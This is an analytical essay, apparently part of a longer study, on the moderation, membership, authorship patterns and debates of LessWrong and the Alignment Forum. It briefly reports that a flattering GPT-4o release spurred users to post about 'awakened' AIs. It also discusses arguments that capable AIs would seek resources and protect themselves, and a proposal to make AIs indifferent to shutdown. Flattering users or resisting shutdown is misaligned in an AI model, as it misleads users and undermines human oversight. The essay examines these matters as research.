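Habryka's defence also depends on members promoting good work when they see it. One writer who was not a full member found that the Alignment Forum carried their comparison of decision theories, but not a post and two questions that they thought more relevant. They couldn't tell whether every moderator had read the other three and turned them down, or whether nobody had looked. An administrator thought it more likely that nobody had looked. One of the eight people who could promote posts confirmed this, admitted to doing so "pretty haphazardly", and wasn't sure they had ever promoted one they didn't already know about.

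The writer asked for an explanation of the process or more control over it. Failing that, they wanted the team to remove all of the writer's work from the Alignment Forum, so that visitors would not judge them by an arbitrary selection. The worry is reasonable, since a researcher's profile there may be the first thing a colleague reads.

Few members did much curating. One member, commenting under Hase's complaint, had promoted the occasional comment but never anyone else's post, and was surprised that Habryka described curation as the main point of membership. Habryka replied that a few people did almost all of it. A newcomer's chances of promotion therefore depended mostly on whether those few, out of 50 to 100 members, happened to read the newcomer's work.

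One of the Alignment Forum's designers concluded that its system of membership and promotion was not working. The plan was to set a very high bar for membership, which made the criteria vague, and to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible. The designers expected that non-members would be happy to post on LessWrong and that their good posts would be promoted to the Alignment Forum. The designer still hesitated to open the forum, because letting people in is easier than removing them after the comments have got worse.

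By August 2021 non-members could submit posts and comments on the Alignment Forum itself and expect a decision in a few days. Habryka had argued against a submission queue at the start of his exchange with Hase, but by the end he was proposing one with a limit of three business days. He said he would withdraw it if the team could not keep up. A commenter suggested letting members work through the queue together, as users do on the programming site Stack Overflow. Habryka wanted his staff to run it for a few months before asking for volunteers.

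The change gave people like Hase a way to ask for a decision, but it did not make membership easier to get. A LessWrong user later complained that the threshold for submitting to the forum was "way, way, way too high" and that LessWrong was therefore the real alignment forum. The complaint is partly right, because everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, so anyone who wants the whole discussion has to read it there. But Habryka intended the two sites to work roughly this way. The arrangement does harm only when good work on LessWrong fails to reach the researchers who could use it, and the haphazard promotion suggests that this sometimes happened.

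### Screening on LessWrong

The Alignment Forum's own rules seem to have changed little since 2021, but a newcomer who posts on LessWrong now has to pass a much stricter check there before anyone can promote the post. Lightcone named three large coding projects for 2025 (a rewrite of the underlying code, better moderation tools and a new front-page feed) and presented them all as work on LessWrong. LessWrong's totals cover the posts on both sites, so it is hard to tell whether the Alignment Forum has become busier.

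The tightening began with ordinary new users. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* announced that they would be moderated more heavily and would need somewhere between 1 and 10 karma before they could vote. According to *[New] Rejected Content Section*, a member of the team reviews each new user's first post or comment before it goes live. Anyone can read what the team has rejected, usually with a reason. This process is more open than the one Hase found on the Alignment Forum, where authors could not tell whether they had been rejected or overlooked.

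People then began using chatbots to help them write. Lightcone reported in December 2025 that new content had more than tripled, and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI writing. Rejections had jumped in March, which Lightcone attributed to the release of an especially flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The new moderation tools cut the time needed to process submissions by about 40%, but if each submission had taken 40% less time while the number tripled, the total work would still have grown by 80% (3 × 0.6 = 1.8).

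In mid-2025 a moderator wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about a self-aware AI that had supposedly emerged in their conversations with a chatbot. A colleague counted an average closer to 8 a day in the latest month, up from less than 1. The moderators were checking about 30 new users on a typical morning, and sometimes 60. One reader suspected that chatbots were sending these users to the site, and spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post such material. All of their answers included LessWrong, and ChatGPT's also included the Alignment Forum.

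Eight months later there were fewer reports of awakenings and more plausible reports of experiments on the internals of language models, often by people who said they were not experts. The moderators sometimes disagreed about whether these were genuine. Theoretical submissions are probably even harder to judge, because an experimenter can supply code and results, while a newcomer's theory of self-reference may consist entirely of prose and share its vocabulary with the chatbot-inspired essays.

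### Rules for AI-written posts

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), the site's first rules on writing with large language models (LLMs), let established users write with an LLM's help if they added significant value and vouched for every claim. The LessWrong team suggested spending at least a minute on every 50 words. An AI agent could post only together with a person who took responsibility for the result, unless it had little-known information that it believed would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

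In practice, a clause against the typical style of an AI assistant amounted to a ban. The moderators enforced it fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on others. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced most of these rules in March 2026. Text that a model wrote or substantially revised must now go in a marked block that names the model, even if a person edited it afterwards. Light editing, help with research, and code need no label. An automatic detector now rejects posts from established users as well as new ones if they score above a threshold, which the team lowered at the same time.

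Their stated reason was that readers treat a post as its author's testimony. If someone asks an author why they are so confident of a claim, "I didn't write that sentence and don't quite believe it" is a poor answer. This matters a good deal for theoretical work, because critics need to argue with someone who holds the position.

First-time users are allowed almost no AI-generated text. A later version of the policy tells people who are not fluent in English to write in their own language and ask a model for a word-for-word translation. That helps researchers abroad, though an author who can't judge the English has to trust that the model hasn't changed a definition.

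Some careful writers feared that the rules would catch them too. *A letter to the Editor*, by a new member, supported the principle but expressed surprise at how many posts the moderators had rejected as suspected AI writing, and raised concerns about borderline cases. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that several of his widely read posts might need the label, because he dictates a draft, has a model turn it into prose and then edits the result. The moderators checked four of these posts, and the detector scored all of them at zero. Habryka said that light editing of dictated text was fine, but he did not trust authors to judge their own cases, since even users with high karma had got it wrong.

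Another writer's experience supports him. The writer had dictated two-thirds of a long series, had a model clean up the transcripts, and was dismayed at the thought of labelling it all. The writer then reread the transcripts, found them "basically useless" to anyone who did not already understand the subject, and replaced nearly every sentence by hand.

A harder case is research that a model has largely done itself. In early 2026 one critic argued to the moderators that automated alignment research should only need to be good. Under the new rules, the critic said, its author would also have to persuade people to read something with a label they associated with rubbish, and so might take it elsewhere. The critic counted only about a dozen posts that moderators had rejected by hand for AI writing in six months, compared with 507 posts accepted in February alone, and thought the site could let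 more through. But the detector had made most of the rejections, so the count of manual rejections is a poor guide to how much AI writing would arrive without it.

A moderator answered that models could not yet produce such research cheaply without a human expert, who could check the result and either write it up or lend it their reputation. The moderator also thought it more than 80% likely that AI laboratories would be the first to achieve this. This answer becomes less convincing as models improve, and it was always weakest for mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof regardless of who wrote it. Such a proof is code, so it presumably needs no label, but a model's explanation of why the theorem matters for alignment does.

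## Who took part and what they worked on

The Alignment Forum admitted few members, and an even smaller group wrote much of its theory. The evidence comes from *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022), which collected thousands of articles on alignment and sorted them by subject.

### Articles up to March 2022

Kirchner and colleagues analysed 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv. A language model turned the title and abstract of each (or the opening paragraphs, if a post had no abstract) into a list of 768 numbers, so that articles on similar subjects got similar lists. A standard clustering method then divided the articles into five groups. The team looked at who wrote most in each group to choose its name, then checked the names against the most common words.

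| Group | Articles | Most prolific author | Top five authors' total | Total as share of articles | Mostly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Stuart Armstrong (154) | 444 | 45% | Alignment Forum |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Sergey Levine (55) | 163 | 29% | arXiv |
| Value alignment | 670 | Stuart Armstrong (54) | 165 | 25% | Alignment Forum |
| AI governance | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) | 70 | 18% | Alignment Forum |
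| Tool alignment | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt (20) | 75 | 13% | arXiv |

"Alignment foundations" means the search for sound formal concepts, and the paper's appendix calls the same group "agent foundations". Agent alignment covers systems that act in an environment, and tool alignment covers systems such as language models that turn an input into an output. Theoretical subjects, in which the team included governance, appeared mostly on the forum, and applied ones mostly on arXiv. Forum posts usually had one author or a few, while some arXiv papers had more than 60. Part of that difference came from the forum's software, because many users could not add co-authors to a post until 2019.

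The 45% for alignment foundations combines Armstrong's 154 articles with those of Scott Garrabrant (95), Abram Demski (94), John Wentworth (57) and a writer called Diffractor (44). It is approximate because an article by two of them counts twice. Even if Demski had written all 94 of his with Garrabrant, which is far more than they can have shared, the five would still account for 350 articles, or 35%.

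Other problems are harder to correct. The Alignment Forum contains the old posts from IAFF, where a handful of people wrote almost entirely about agent foundations, so the import probably made the group larger and more concentrated. A two-paragraph note also counts as much as a long post that took months. The five groups add up to 3,201 articles, 356 more than the two sources supplied, so the table may include some papers that the team added later.

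The paper also measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which uses every author instead of the top five:

*G* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> |*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*j*</sub>| / (2*n*²*m*)

Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of articles by author *i*, *n* is the number of authors and *m* is the average per author. If everyone writes the same number, *G* is 0. If three people write one article each and a fourth writes nine, *G* is 48 / (2 × 16 × 3) = 0.5. By this measure too, a few people wrote a disproportionate share of the articles on alignment foundations.

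The split between theory on the forum and applied work on arXiv is probably real, but the way the team gathered papers exaggerates the forum's share of the field. They took every forum post but only those arXiv papers that they or earlier bibliographers had identified as alignment research. They later trained a program that found 4,621 more papers, which cuts the forum's share from 75% to 29%. The program was not very accurate. Given a known alignment paper and a paper that alignment researchers had merely cited, it would rate the alignment paper higher about three times in four. The analysis also left out journal articles that were not on arXiv, so it would miss a philosopher who wrote about Newcomb's problem only in journals.

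### Newer counts

The team downloaded the posts on 21 March 2022, just before the mix of subjects on LessWrong changed. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022) reports that no core subject had made up more than 30% of the site's posts in 2021. From April 2022, the number of posts about AI multiplied while the number of other posts stayed constant, and AI often filled almost the whole front page. So the figures for alignment foundations describe the period before most of today's writers arrived.

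*From Paperclips to Bombs* counts 901 LessWrong posts on AI risk and alignment between November 2021 and November 2023, written by 454 authors, or about two posts each. It also counts 12,768 comments by 1,622 people. This group looks much broader than the five people who dominated alignment foundations, but the newer count covers AI risk in general, including the misuse of chatbots. Nobody seems to have repeated the older count for theory alone.

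The study also sorted the posts into "abstract" ones, about future superintelligent systems, and "tangible" ones, about the misuse of existing systems. In the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% to 39.5%. The study concludes that LessWrong has no separate camps, because by its broadest measure 94% of authors wrote both kinds. That number is hard to believe, because 94% of the 454 authors, at two posts each, would account for at least 854 posts, leaving only 47 for the other 27 authors and for anyone who wrote more than two. The calculation may have left out people who posted only once, who are probably numerous.

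The same study cites a 2023 survey of LessWrong users. Of the 558 respondents, 89% were male at birth, 79% were white and half lived in the United States. The median age was 29. Two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, and 57% worked in computing. The respondents chose to answer, and most of them probably never wrote about alignment, but LessWrong's users were clearly not a cross-section of the public, even though anyone could register.

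### Researchers who read without writing

Post counts leave out researchers who read the forums without posting. Most of the people Wei Dai met at the 2019 retreat did not post. Dai believed that many of them read at least some of the posts, but he had no chance to ask why they did not write.

In *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, Dai guessed from his own experience what discouraged people from participating. Besides the low scores and slow exchanges already described, he suspected that people disliked harsh criticism, felt ignored when someone stopped replying, and felt they had lost an argument when the other person got more votes. He later added the fear of leaving a public record of being wrong. He thought the problem would be hard to fix because people differ in how much unpleasantness they can stand, so a forum harsh enough to drive away thick-skinned people with poor ideas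 will also drive away sensitive people with good ones.

Several respondents had more ordinary reasons for not commenting. One expected no benefit and preferred talking to friends and "high-status strangers" rather than "internet randos". Another checked obsessively for replies after every comment and sometimes kept quiet to avoid doing so. They also felt that a comment had to be useful, and that the hour it took might be better spent on a textbook.

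One participant who worked alone wanted more discussion on the forums, but was not surprised that people who could talk face to face at retreats rarely posted. Researchers with colleagues nearby have little to gain from a comment thread, while independent researchers may have nowhere else to discuss their work. If so, the forums would over-represent isolated people even if every feature worked perfectly. Another participant suspected that the forums also selected for temperament, because most commenters liked to sit alone and write out their thoughts.

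All of this comes from people who were willing to explain themselves in a LessWrong comment. Dai had asked about the people who weren't, and he suggested that the site's team survey them.

### Viewpoint X

Rohin Shah's main reason for staying away was that he did not share the audience's assumptions. He first called these "the MIRI viewpoint" and then, because that was not quite right, "viewpoint X". He listed five features:

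- a strong focus on extremely superintelligent AI
- a strong focus on utility functions, which assign a number to every outcome an agent might care about
- the demand that any idea connect, by a series of logical steps, to a complete solution to AI safety
- a preference for exact precision over robustness to errors, as if safety were a problem in science and not in engineering
- a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail

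Shah thought three of these were reasonable in moderation. He objected most to the emphasis on precision and to treating AI systems as if they maximise a utility function that someone could write down. He expected that criticism from people who held those views would be of little use to him, but that he would feel obliged to answer it.

When Dai asked whether the bias showed in votes, posts or replies, Shah said all three. In his series on value learning, he had written the first two chapters partly to lead readers with viewpoint X towards his own view in the third, but the third got fewer votes. He classed all of the last 20 or so posts on the Alignment Forum as viewpoint X, leaving out newsletters and a retrospective, and he could not remember any comments from outside that viewpoint.

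The votes are weaker evidence than they look, because readers drop out of any long series, which lowers the last chapter's scores most. But some posts in the first chapter, on what happens when an AI has the wrong model of human behaviour, also scored lower, which their position cannot explain. One person classified the posts using only his own judgement, and he admitted that he had not defined the category precisely.

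Dai accepted much of the complaint but disputed parts of the description. He wrote that many MIRI researchers had backed away from demanding a complete chain of steps to a solution, or said they had never held that view. He found it frightening that almost nobody knew how their current work would lead to a full solution. He also asked whether Shah wanted a separate place to talk to people with similar views, and said he would like to listen in.

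Shah already had such people around him, many of them at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He explained that the lack of anyone on the forum who thought as he did put him off more than the features of viewpoint X, which did not strongly discourage him. Such a shortage can persist because each person who leaves over it makes the next more likely to leave. Shah kept posting, however, and three years later he was among the five most prolific authors in value alignment, with 25 articles in Kirchner and colleagues' count.

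The researcher who objected to karma had gone through the Alignment Forum's list of users and found one school of thought, viewpoint X, over-represented there. If he was right, the majority on the forum also had the power to promote work and cast the votes that made up the Alignment Forum score.

### The charge of insularity

Outsiders have made a similar complaint about AI safety as a whole. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, they looked at four areas of the community's work: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions.

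Ahmed and colleagues treat forums mainly as a way to build a community. They imagine a student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company and spends the evenings reading safety papers that forum users have posted. The same community has then influenced the student's career and supplied the research the student trusts, so in their account recruitment and research reinforce each other.

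Journals also recruit people into a field, but few people find their friends or their first job through a journal. The argument is therefore plausible for LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded partly to find and train researchers. But it describes AI safety as a whole, and it cannot separate the effect of a forum from the effects of money, friendship and shared beliefs.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts more weight on money and friendship. It describes researchers and funders who live and work in the same few buildings in a few cities, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. It argues that ideas get too little scrutiny and that research concentrates on a few favoured ones. The criticism also applies to Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is one of the largest funders in that circle.

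According to the article, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum benefit from quick, detailed discussions that are rare in traditional venues, but they also put academics off. Its examples of unsubstantiated claims on LessWrong include the idea that AIs might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on the forum that such claims lead some established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but feel certain.

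The criticism is fair if someone claims that real AI systems will behave this way. It is less fair to decision theory, which studies ideal agents, but an academic who reads about the idea in a forum post may not see the difference.

Academics' attitudes also contributed to the separation. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

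A similar divide exists among people who publish papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed co-authorship in more than 6,000 papers and found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own group, with fragile links between the two. Forum features such as comment threads and karma are unlikely to explain this pattern.

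Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, argues that the community is too international and professionally varied to dismiss as insular. But he includes people who share its worries, such as journalists and biologists, whether or not they call themselves members. A community defined so loosely will look diverse, so we can infer little from that about the few dozen people who wrote theory on the Alignment Forum.

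### People who entered through the forums

The better defence of the forums is that they let in people whom universities would have rejected or overlooked. The clearest example is Dai, an independent researcher who wrote a LessWrong post on decision theory that MIRI cited. In 2021 Wentworth, the fourth most prolific author in alignment foundations, published an Alignment Forum guide to becoming an independent alignment researcher.

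Diffractor, in fifth place, is a pseudonym. The author may have had credentials, but readers could follow Diffractor's 44 articles, including the infra-Bayesian work with Vanessa Kosoy, without knowing the author's name, degree or employer. An anonymous author would have a much harder time getting a university post or a speaking slot at a conference.

Public writing also helps recruiters assess people they don't know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that when he recruited for a new research team, people he already knew were much easier to assess than an applicant who was "literally a random person from the internet". A stranger who has written 20 good posts is easier to assess, because anyone can read the posts and the objections to them.

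These cases do not show how often newcomers succeeded, because those who did left long records, while someone who wrote two ignored posts and gave up is almost impossible to trace. Dai was an outsider to universities, but he had spent years on mailing lists and knew many of the people who would judge his ideas. Peter Hase had a strong academic record and still could not get into the Alignment Forum, which suggests that credentials counted for little there.

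### Did design or interest come first?

The forum's concentration on theory probably came mostly from people's interests. MIRI built IAFF for agent foundations, and theorists had few other venues, so theory would probably have collected there even without votes or membership rules.

Later changes in subject also fit this explanation. Posts about AI surged in April 2022, and posts about the misuse of existing systems increased after ChatGPT was released. LessWrong gave more weight to votes from users with more karma before and after these changes. If this voting system had determined what people wrote about, the subjects should have changed less.

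But design could still have enlarged a majority that was already there. Suppose a forum has 60 members, of whom 48 hold one view and 12 another. Each member has a 5% chance of reading a given newcomer's work, and gets excited only about work that fits their own view. If the administrators want at least three excited members before they admit someone, a newcomer who agrees with the majority has a 43% chance of admission, while an equally good newcomer who agrees with the minority has a 2% chance. The majority is only four times as large as the minority, but newcomers who agree with it are more than twenty times as likely to get in, even though nobody is rejected for their views.

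Real members are less narrow than this, and the administrators also invited people whose work they knew from elsewhere, so the true effect must be smaller. Members could easily miss it, because they would see only a steady supply of newcomers who happened to agree with them.

IAFF's rule against machine learning had a more direct effect, since at least one reader refused to join because of it. The effect on Shah was less direct. His views came from his own research rather than any forum, but the lack of like-minded people there affected how much he wrote.

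Kirchner and colleagues published their dataset, so someone could test this further by tracking individual authors' posts over time. If people already had their interests when they joined, their earliest posts should be about the subjects they later became known for. If the forum changed their interests, newcomers should start with varied interests and shift towards the majority's, and those who didn't shift should stop posting sooner.

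## How disagreements ended

The forums had no editor to settle disagreements about theory. Some ended because someone proved a theorem, because the two sides found they were defending different claims, or because the date set for a prediction arrived, while others never ended.

### Programs that read each other's code

In 2009 Dai asked whether two AIs that could not read each other's code should cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If they can read it, cooperation is easy to get. Each program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and nobody can take advantage of them. But if one programmer renames a variable, the programs no longer match and both defect.

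A more flexible program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The outcome when two FairBots meet is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that they cooperate. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. For any statement *P*, if the system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*.

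Suppose different people wrote the FairBots F and G, and let *P* be the statement that both cooperate when they play each other.

1. If *P* is provable, then "F cooperates" and "G cooperates" are each provable too.
2. F cooperates if there is a proof that G does, and G cooperates if there is a proof that F does. So if *P* is provable, both cooperate, and *P* is true.
3. The first two steps rely only on the definitions of the programs, so the formal system can prove them itself.
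4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove *P*. Each program finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) turned this idea into a general framework. Its agents can cooperate without having identical code, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. The obvious weakness of one agent, FairBot, is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect and score more. PrudentBot fixes this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

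LaVictoire announced the preprint on LessWrong and traced it to ideas about decision theory that had appeared there. The paper came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013, so at least some of the work took place in person, but the problem came from the forum, where readers already understood it.

The proof closed the question because anyone who still doubted that differently written programs could cooperate safely had to find a faulty step. The authors' karma and stamina in a comment thread made no difference. The narrowness of the question also helped. The result does not tell a programmer which program to submit. An opponent might, for example, cooperate only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with an unconditional defector. PrudentBot and this opponent would defect against each other, so PrudentBot would do worse than a program that always cooperates. The original proof also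 assumed unlimited time to search for proofs, though Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources.

### What coherence theorems imply

The coherence dispute was about whether a mathematical result supported a prediction about real AI systems, so a proof alone could not end it. If an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap, a trader can make three swaps, collect three cents, and leave it with the fruit it started with. *Coherence theorems* generalise this kind of argument. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that if an agent's choices between gambles meet a few conditions, one can describe it as having a utility function and choosing the gamble with the highest expected utility.

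Yudkowsky used coherence theorems to argue that an AI much cleverer than people would look to them like an expected utility maximiser, because it would have noticed any inconsistency they could exploit. Some readers concluded that the theorems also showed that a superintelligent AI would pursue goals, and would therefore gather resources and protect itself.

In 2018 Rohin Shah objected on the Alignment Forum that *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far, and define

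*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would take action *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent gets the full score at every step by doing what it was going to do anyway. A robot that twitches forever is a perfect maximiser by this standard, yet it has no goals in any ordinary sense. So the theorem cannot rule out a superintelligent AI without goals.

A researcher who had co-written an earlier paper with a similar construction pointed out a gap. Suppose the agent would switch itself off at step 3, which scores 3 points. If it instead stayed on at step 3 and then behaved as expected until step 10, it would score 9, so the function rewards the wrong behaviour. The fix is to give the agent no points from its first deviation onwards. Shah agreed and said he had assumed the agent runs forever.

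The larger objection was that Shah had refuted something Yudkowsky never meant. One reviewer thought Yudkowsky's real claim was that if an agent has goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. Another reader noted that Yudkowsky's examples concerned preferences about states of the world, not whole histories. An agent that cares about histories might enjoy trading fruit in circles. Shah replied that this was his point, because the restriction to states is an extra assumption that is not part of the theorem. He added that readers came away with the stronger claim whether or not Yudkowsky had intended it.

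In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Grace argued that an agent with inconsistent goals has a reason to make them consistent. Shah replied in the comments that she had mistaken his target. Grace then wrote out the argument in numbered steps and distinguished an agent that *weakly* has goals, meaning it has some drive towards something at least sometimes, from one that pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence can push an agent from weakly having goals towards pursuing them consistently and effectively. His objection was to the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all.

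Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, suggested that part of the disagreement came from the word "imply" in the title of Shah's post. In everyday English it can mean "make likely", whereas Shah meant that the conclusion did not follow logically. The title now uses "entail". Grace summarised the dispute in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, and Shah approved the summary.

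This is about as well as a forum argument can end. Grace could check her reading of Shah's view with Shah himself, and the thread recorded their agreement. But they still did not know how strong the pressure towards consistent goals would be. Grace thought an agent with no goals would probably face no such pressure, but she was unsure whether the pressure became strong once an agent was slightly goal-directed or only once it was highly goal-directed. Shah had meanwhile come to think goal-directed AI more likely, for a reason unrelated to the theorems. He now thought it more likely that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, would produce powerful AI, and he thought such training would probably produce goals.

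Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, rejected the terms of the agreement. He compared expected utility to health points in a game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. He said that one can prove theorems about health points, and that they have some connection to real health, but that an engineer trying to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about livers. Ngo thought nobody yet knew what it meant for a real agent to maximise expected utility. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points would still greatly help a doctor decide which patients to treat first. Ngo granted this, but worried about people using utility to design minds.

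In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the argument on different grounds. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes *completeness*: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent cannot rank a job in Rome against a job in Paris, whether or not the Paris job comes with a small bonus. A trader might get it to swap Paris with the bonus for Rome, then Rome for Paris without the bonus, leaving it worse off than at the start. Thornley answered that the agent can protect itself by never taking an option worse than one it has already given up. It then avoids the loss, although no single utility function captures its preferences.

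One critic soon replied that Thornley's title, which denied that there were any coherence theorems, was wrong because the theorems he cited were real and relevant. The critic also wanted a stronger case against completeness, but was too busy to give details. John Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that an agent with incomplete preferences could often do better by committing in advance to particular trades, which would tend to fill the gaps in its preferences. Thornley continued to defend incomplete preferences and proposed deliberately giving them to AIs, so that they would have no preference about when people shut them down. By the end, the two sides agreed about what the classical theorems assume, but not about whether a capable agent would keep the gaps.

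Other readers reopened even the part of the disagreement that Shah and Grace had settled. Somebody asked whether Yudkowsky had ever answered Shah's post, and Shah said not that he knew of. Years after the post, a defender of the original argument took up the subject again because it had resurfaced on Twitter. The defender argued that training would eliminate an AI that enjoyed going round in circles, because training rewards results. Another participant answered that this was a good reason to expect goals, but that it came from how people train AI and not from a theorem. Grace had reached much the same conclusion in a thread with Shah in 2021. Anyone could have found that thread, but newcomers did not have to read it before joining the discussion.

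### A forecast with a deadline

Christiano and Yudkowsky had a wider disagreement about how suddenly AI would transform the world. In November 2021 they looked for a question that they would answer differently and that events would soon settle. They found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems over two days.

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiads of 2022 to 2025. To count, an AI had to be built before the contest and work within the contest's time limits.

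| Event | Christiano | Yudkowsky | At the 2025 Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI earns a gold medal | 8% | at least 16% | Happened |
| An AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | no figure | Not by either gold-level system |

The "hardest problem" was normally the sixth, with exceptions for certain combinations of subjects. No money was at stake. Christiano proposed scoring the forecasts in *bits*, with a forecaster gaining one bit for giving the actual outcome twice the probability the other did. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit if an AI won gold. If no AI did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano urged Yudkowsky to state a higher number if he wanted more credit for being right, and eventually treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

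A reader set up a market on the forecasting site Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted detailed conditions there under which he would concede. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language. Only complete solutions counted, and the system had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours. The developers could not adjust it after seeing the questions, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. The original exchange had left the deadline ambiguous, because Yudkowsky had referred to "the end of 2025" and not to that summer's Olympiad. Christiano said he would have put the probability at about 10% for the later deadline.

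In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's experimental model solved the first five problems and earned 35 of 42 points. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Christiano confirmed the result, and the market resolved to yes.

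Yudkowsky had the better forecast, but both men had thought the event unlikely. A reader who had trusted them equally, and who treated the forecasts as a fair test of their views, would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano had first suggested updating this way, then moved the suggestion to a footnote and called it unreasonable as a prescription because neither man had thought carefully about the question. A commenter who knew how little work had gone into the forecasts would have shifted the weight given to each man by only about 5%. Christiano's number also came partly from misjudging the contest. His first guesses were far lower, and he raised them within days because he had looked at old problems and medal thresholds, not because of any news about AI.

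The result bears on the wider dispute because Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to about 50%. He had also said that a surprise in automated theorem proving would be weak evidence about progress in fields with heavy investment, because few people had been working on it and there was hardly a trend to extrapolate.

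By 2025 large companies were competing on mathematics, and a Google DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard the year before. The gold therefore followed fast but visible progress, which fits Christiano's general picture better than a sudden leap would have. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives another reason for caution. The five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones that AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. The same AI might have won a different medal on a slightly different set of problems.

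The forecasts ended one disagreement cleanly because the two men had written down numbers and a deadline. The public record also helped, because Christiano could quote the original exchange when its wording turned out to be ambiguous. But after the result, one reader said they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

### Debates that stopped without ending

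The disagreement behind the Olympiad forecasts goes back to the 2008 debate on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might improve its own design, use the improvement to find the next one, and overtake the rest of the world very quickly. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations that firms would buy, copy and sell. He thought growth might become extremely fast, but that the whole economy would speed up together and no single project would leave it behind.

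Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as evidence, so an example that impressed one could look irrelevant to the other. Hanson relied on the history of economic growth and on concepts that economists had tested in many cases. Yudkowsky thought that self-improving AI was too unlike anything in that history, and reasoned from how such a system would work.

The blog gave Hanson and Yudkowsky room for long posts, but nothing required either man to answer the other's best point. A moderator might have insisted that they agree on a definition of the rapid takeoff they were debating, or asked each what he would expect to see in five years if he was wrong. Without one, they wrote closing statements and moved on. They debated again in person in 2011. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned Go without studying human games and beat the version that had defeated a world champion.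 Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, while Hanson thought that success at one board game showed little about the economy.

From late 2021, MIRI published logs of conversations that Yudkowsky had held with Ngo, Christiano, Shah and others, mostly in a private chat. Colours distinguished the main speakers from other participants, and chat from emails and later additions. The last log included an invitation to a public question session with several of the participants.

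Chat let people interrupt an argument as soon as they misunderstood it, an advantage Shah had noticed in private messages in 2019. Publishing the logs let outsiders see the false starts as well as the conclusions. Shah also summarized the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky for his newsletter, then revised the summary after discussion. But a chat log follows the order in which people thought of things, so it takes far longer to read than an essay by one of the speakers. Participants could also still stop when they got tired, as Hanson could.

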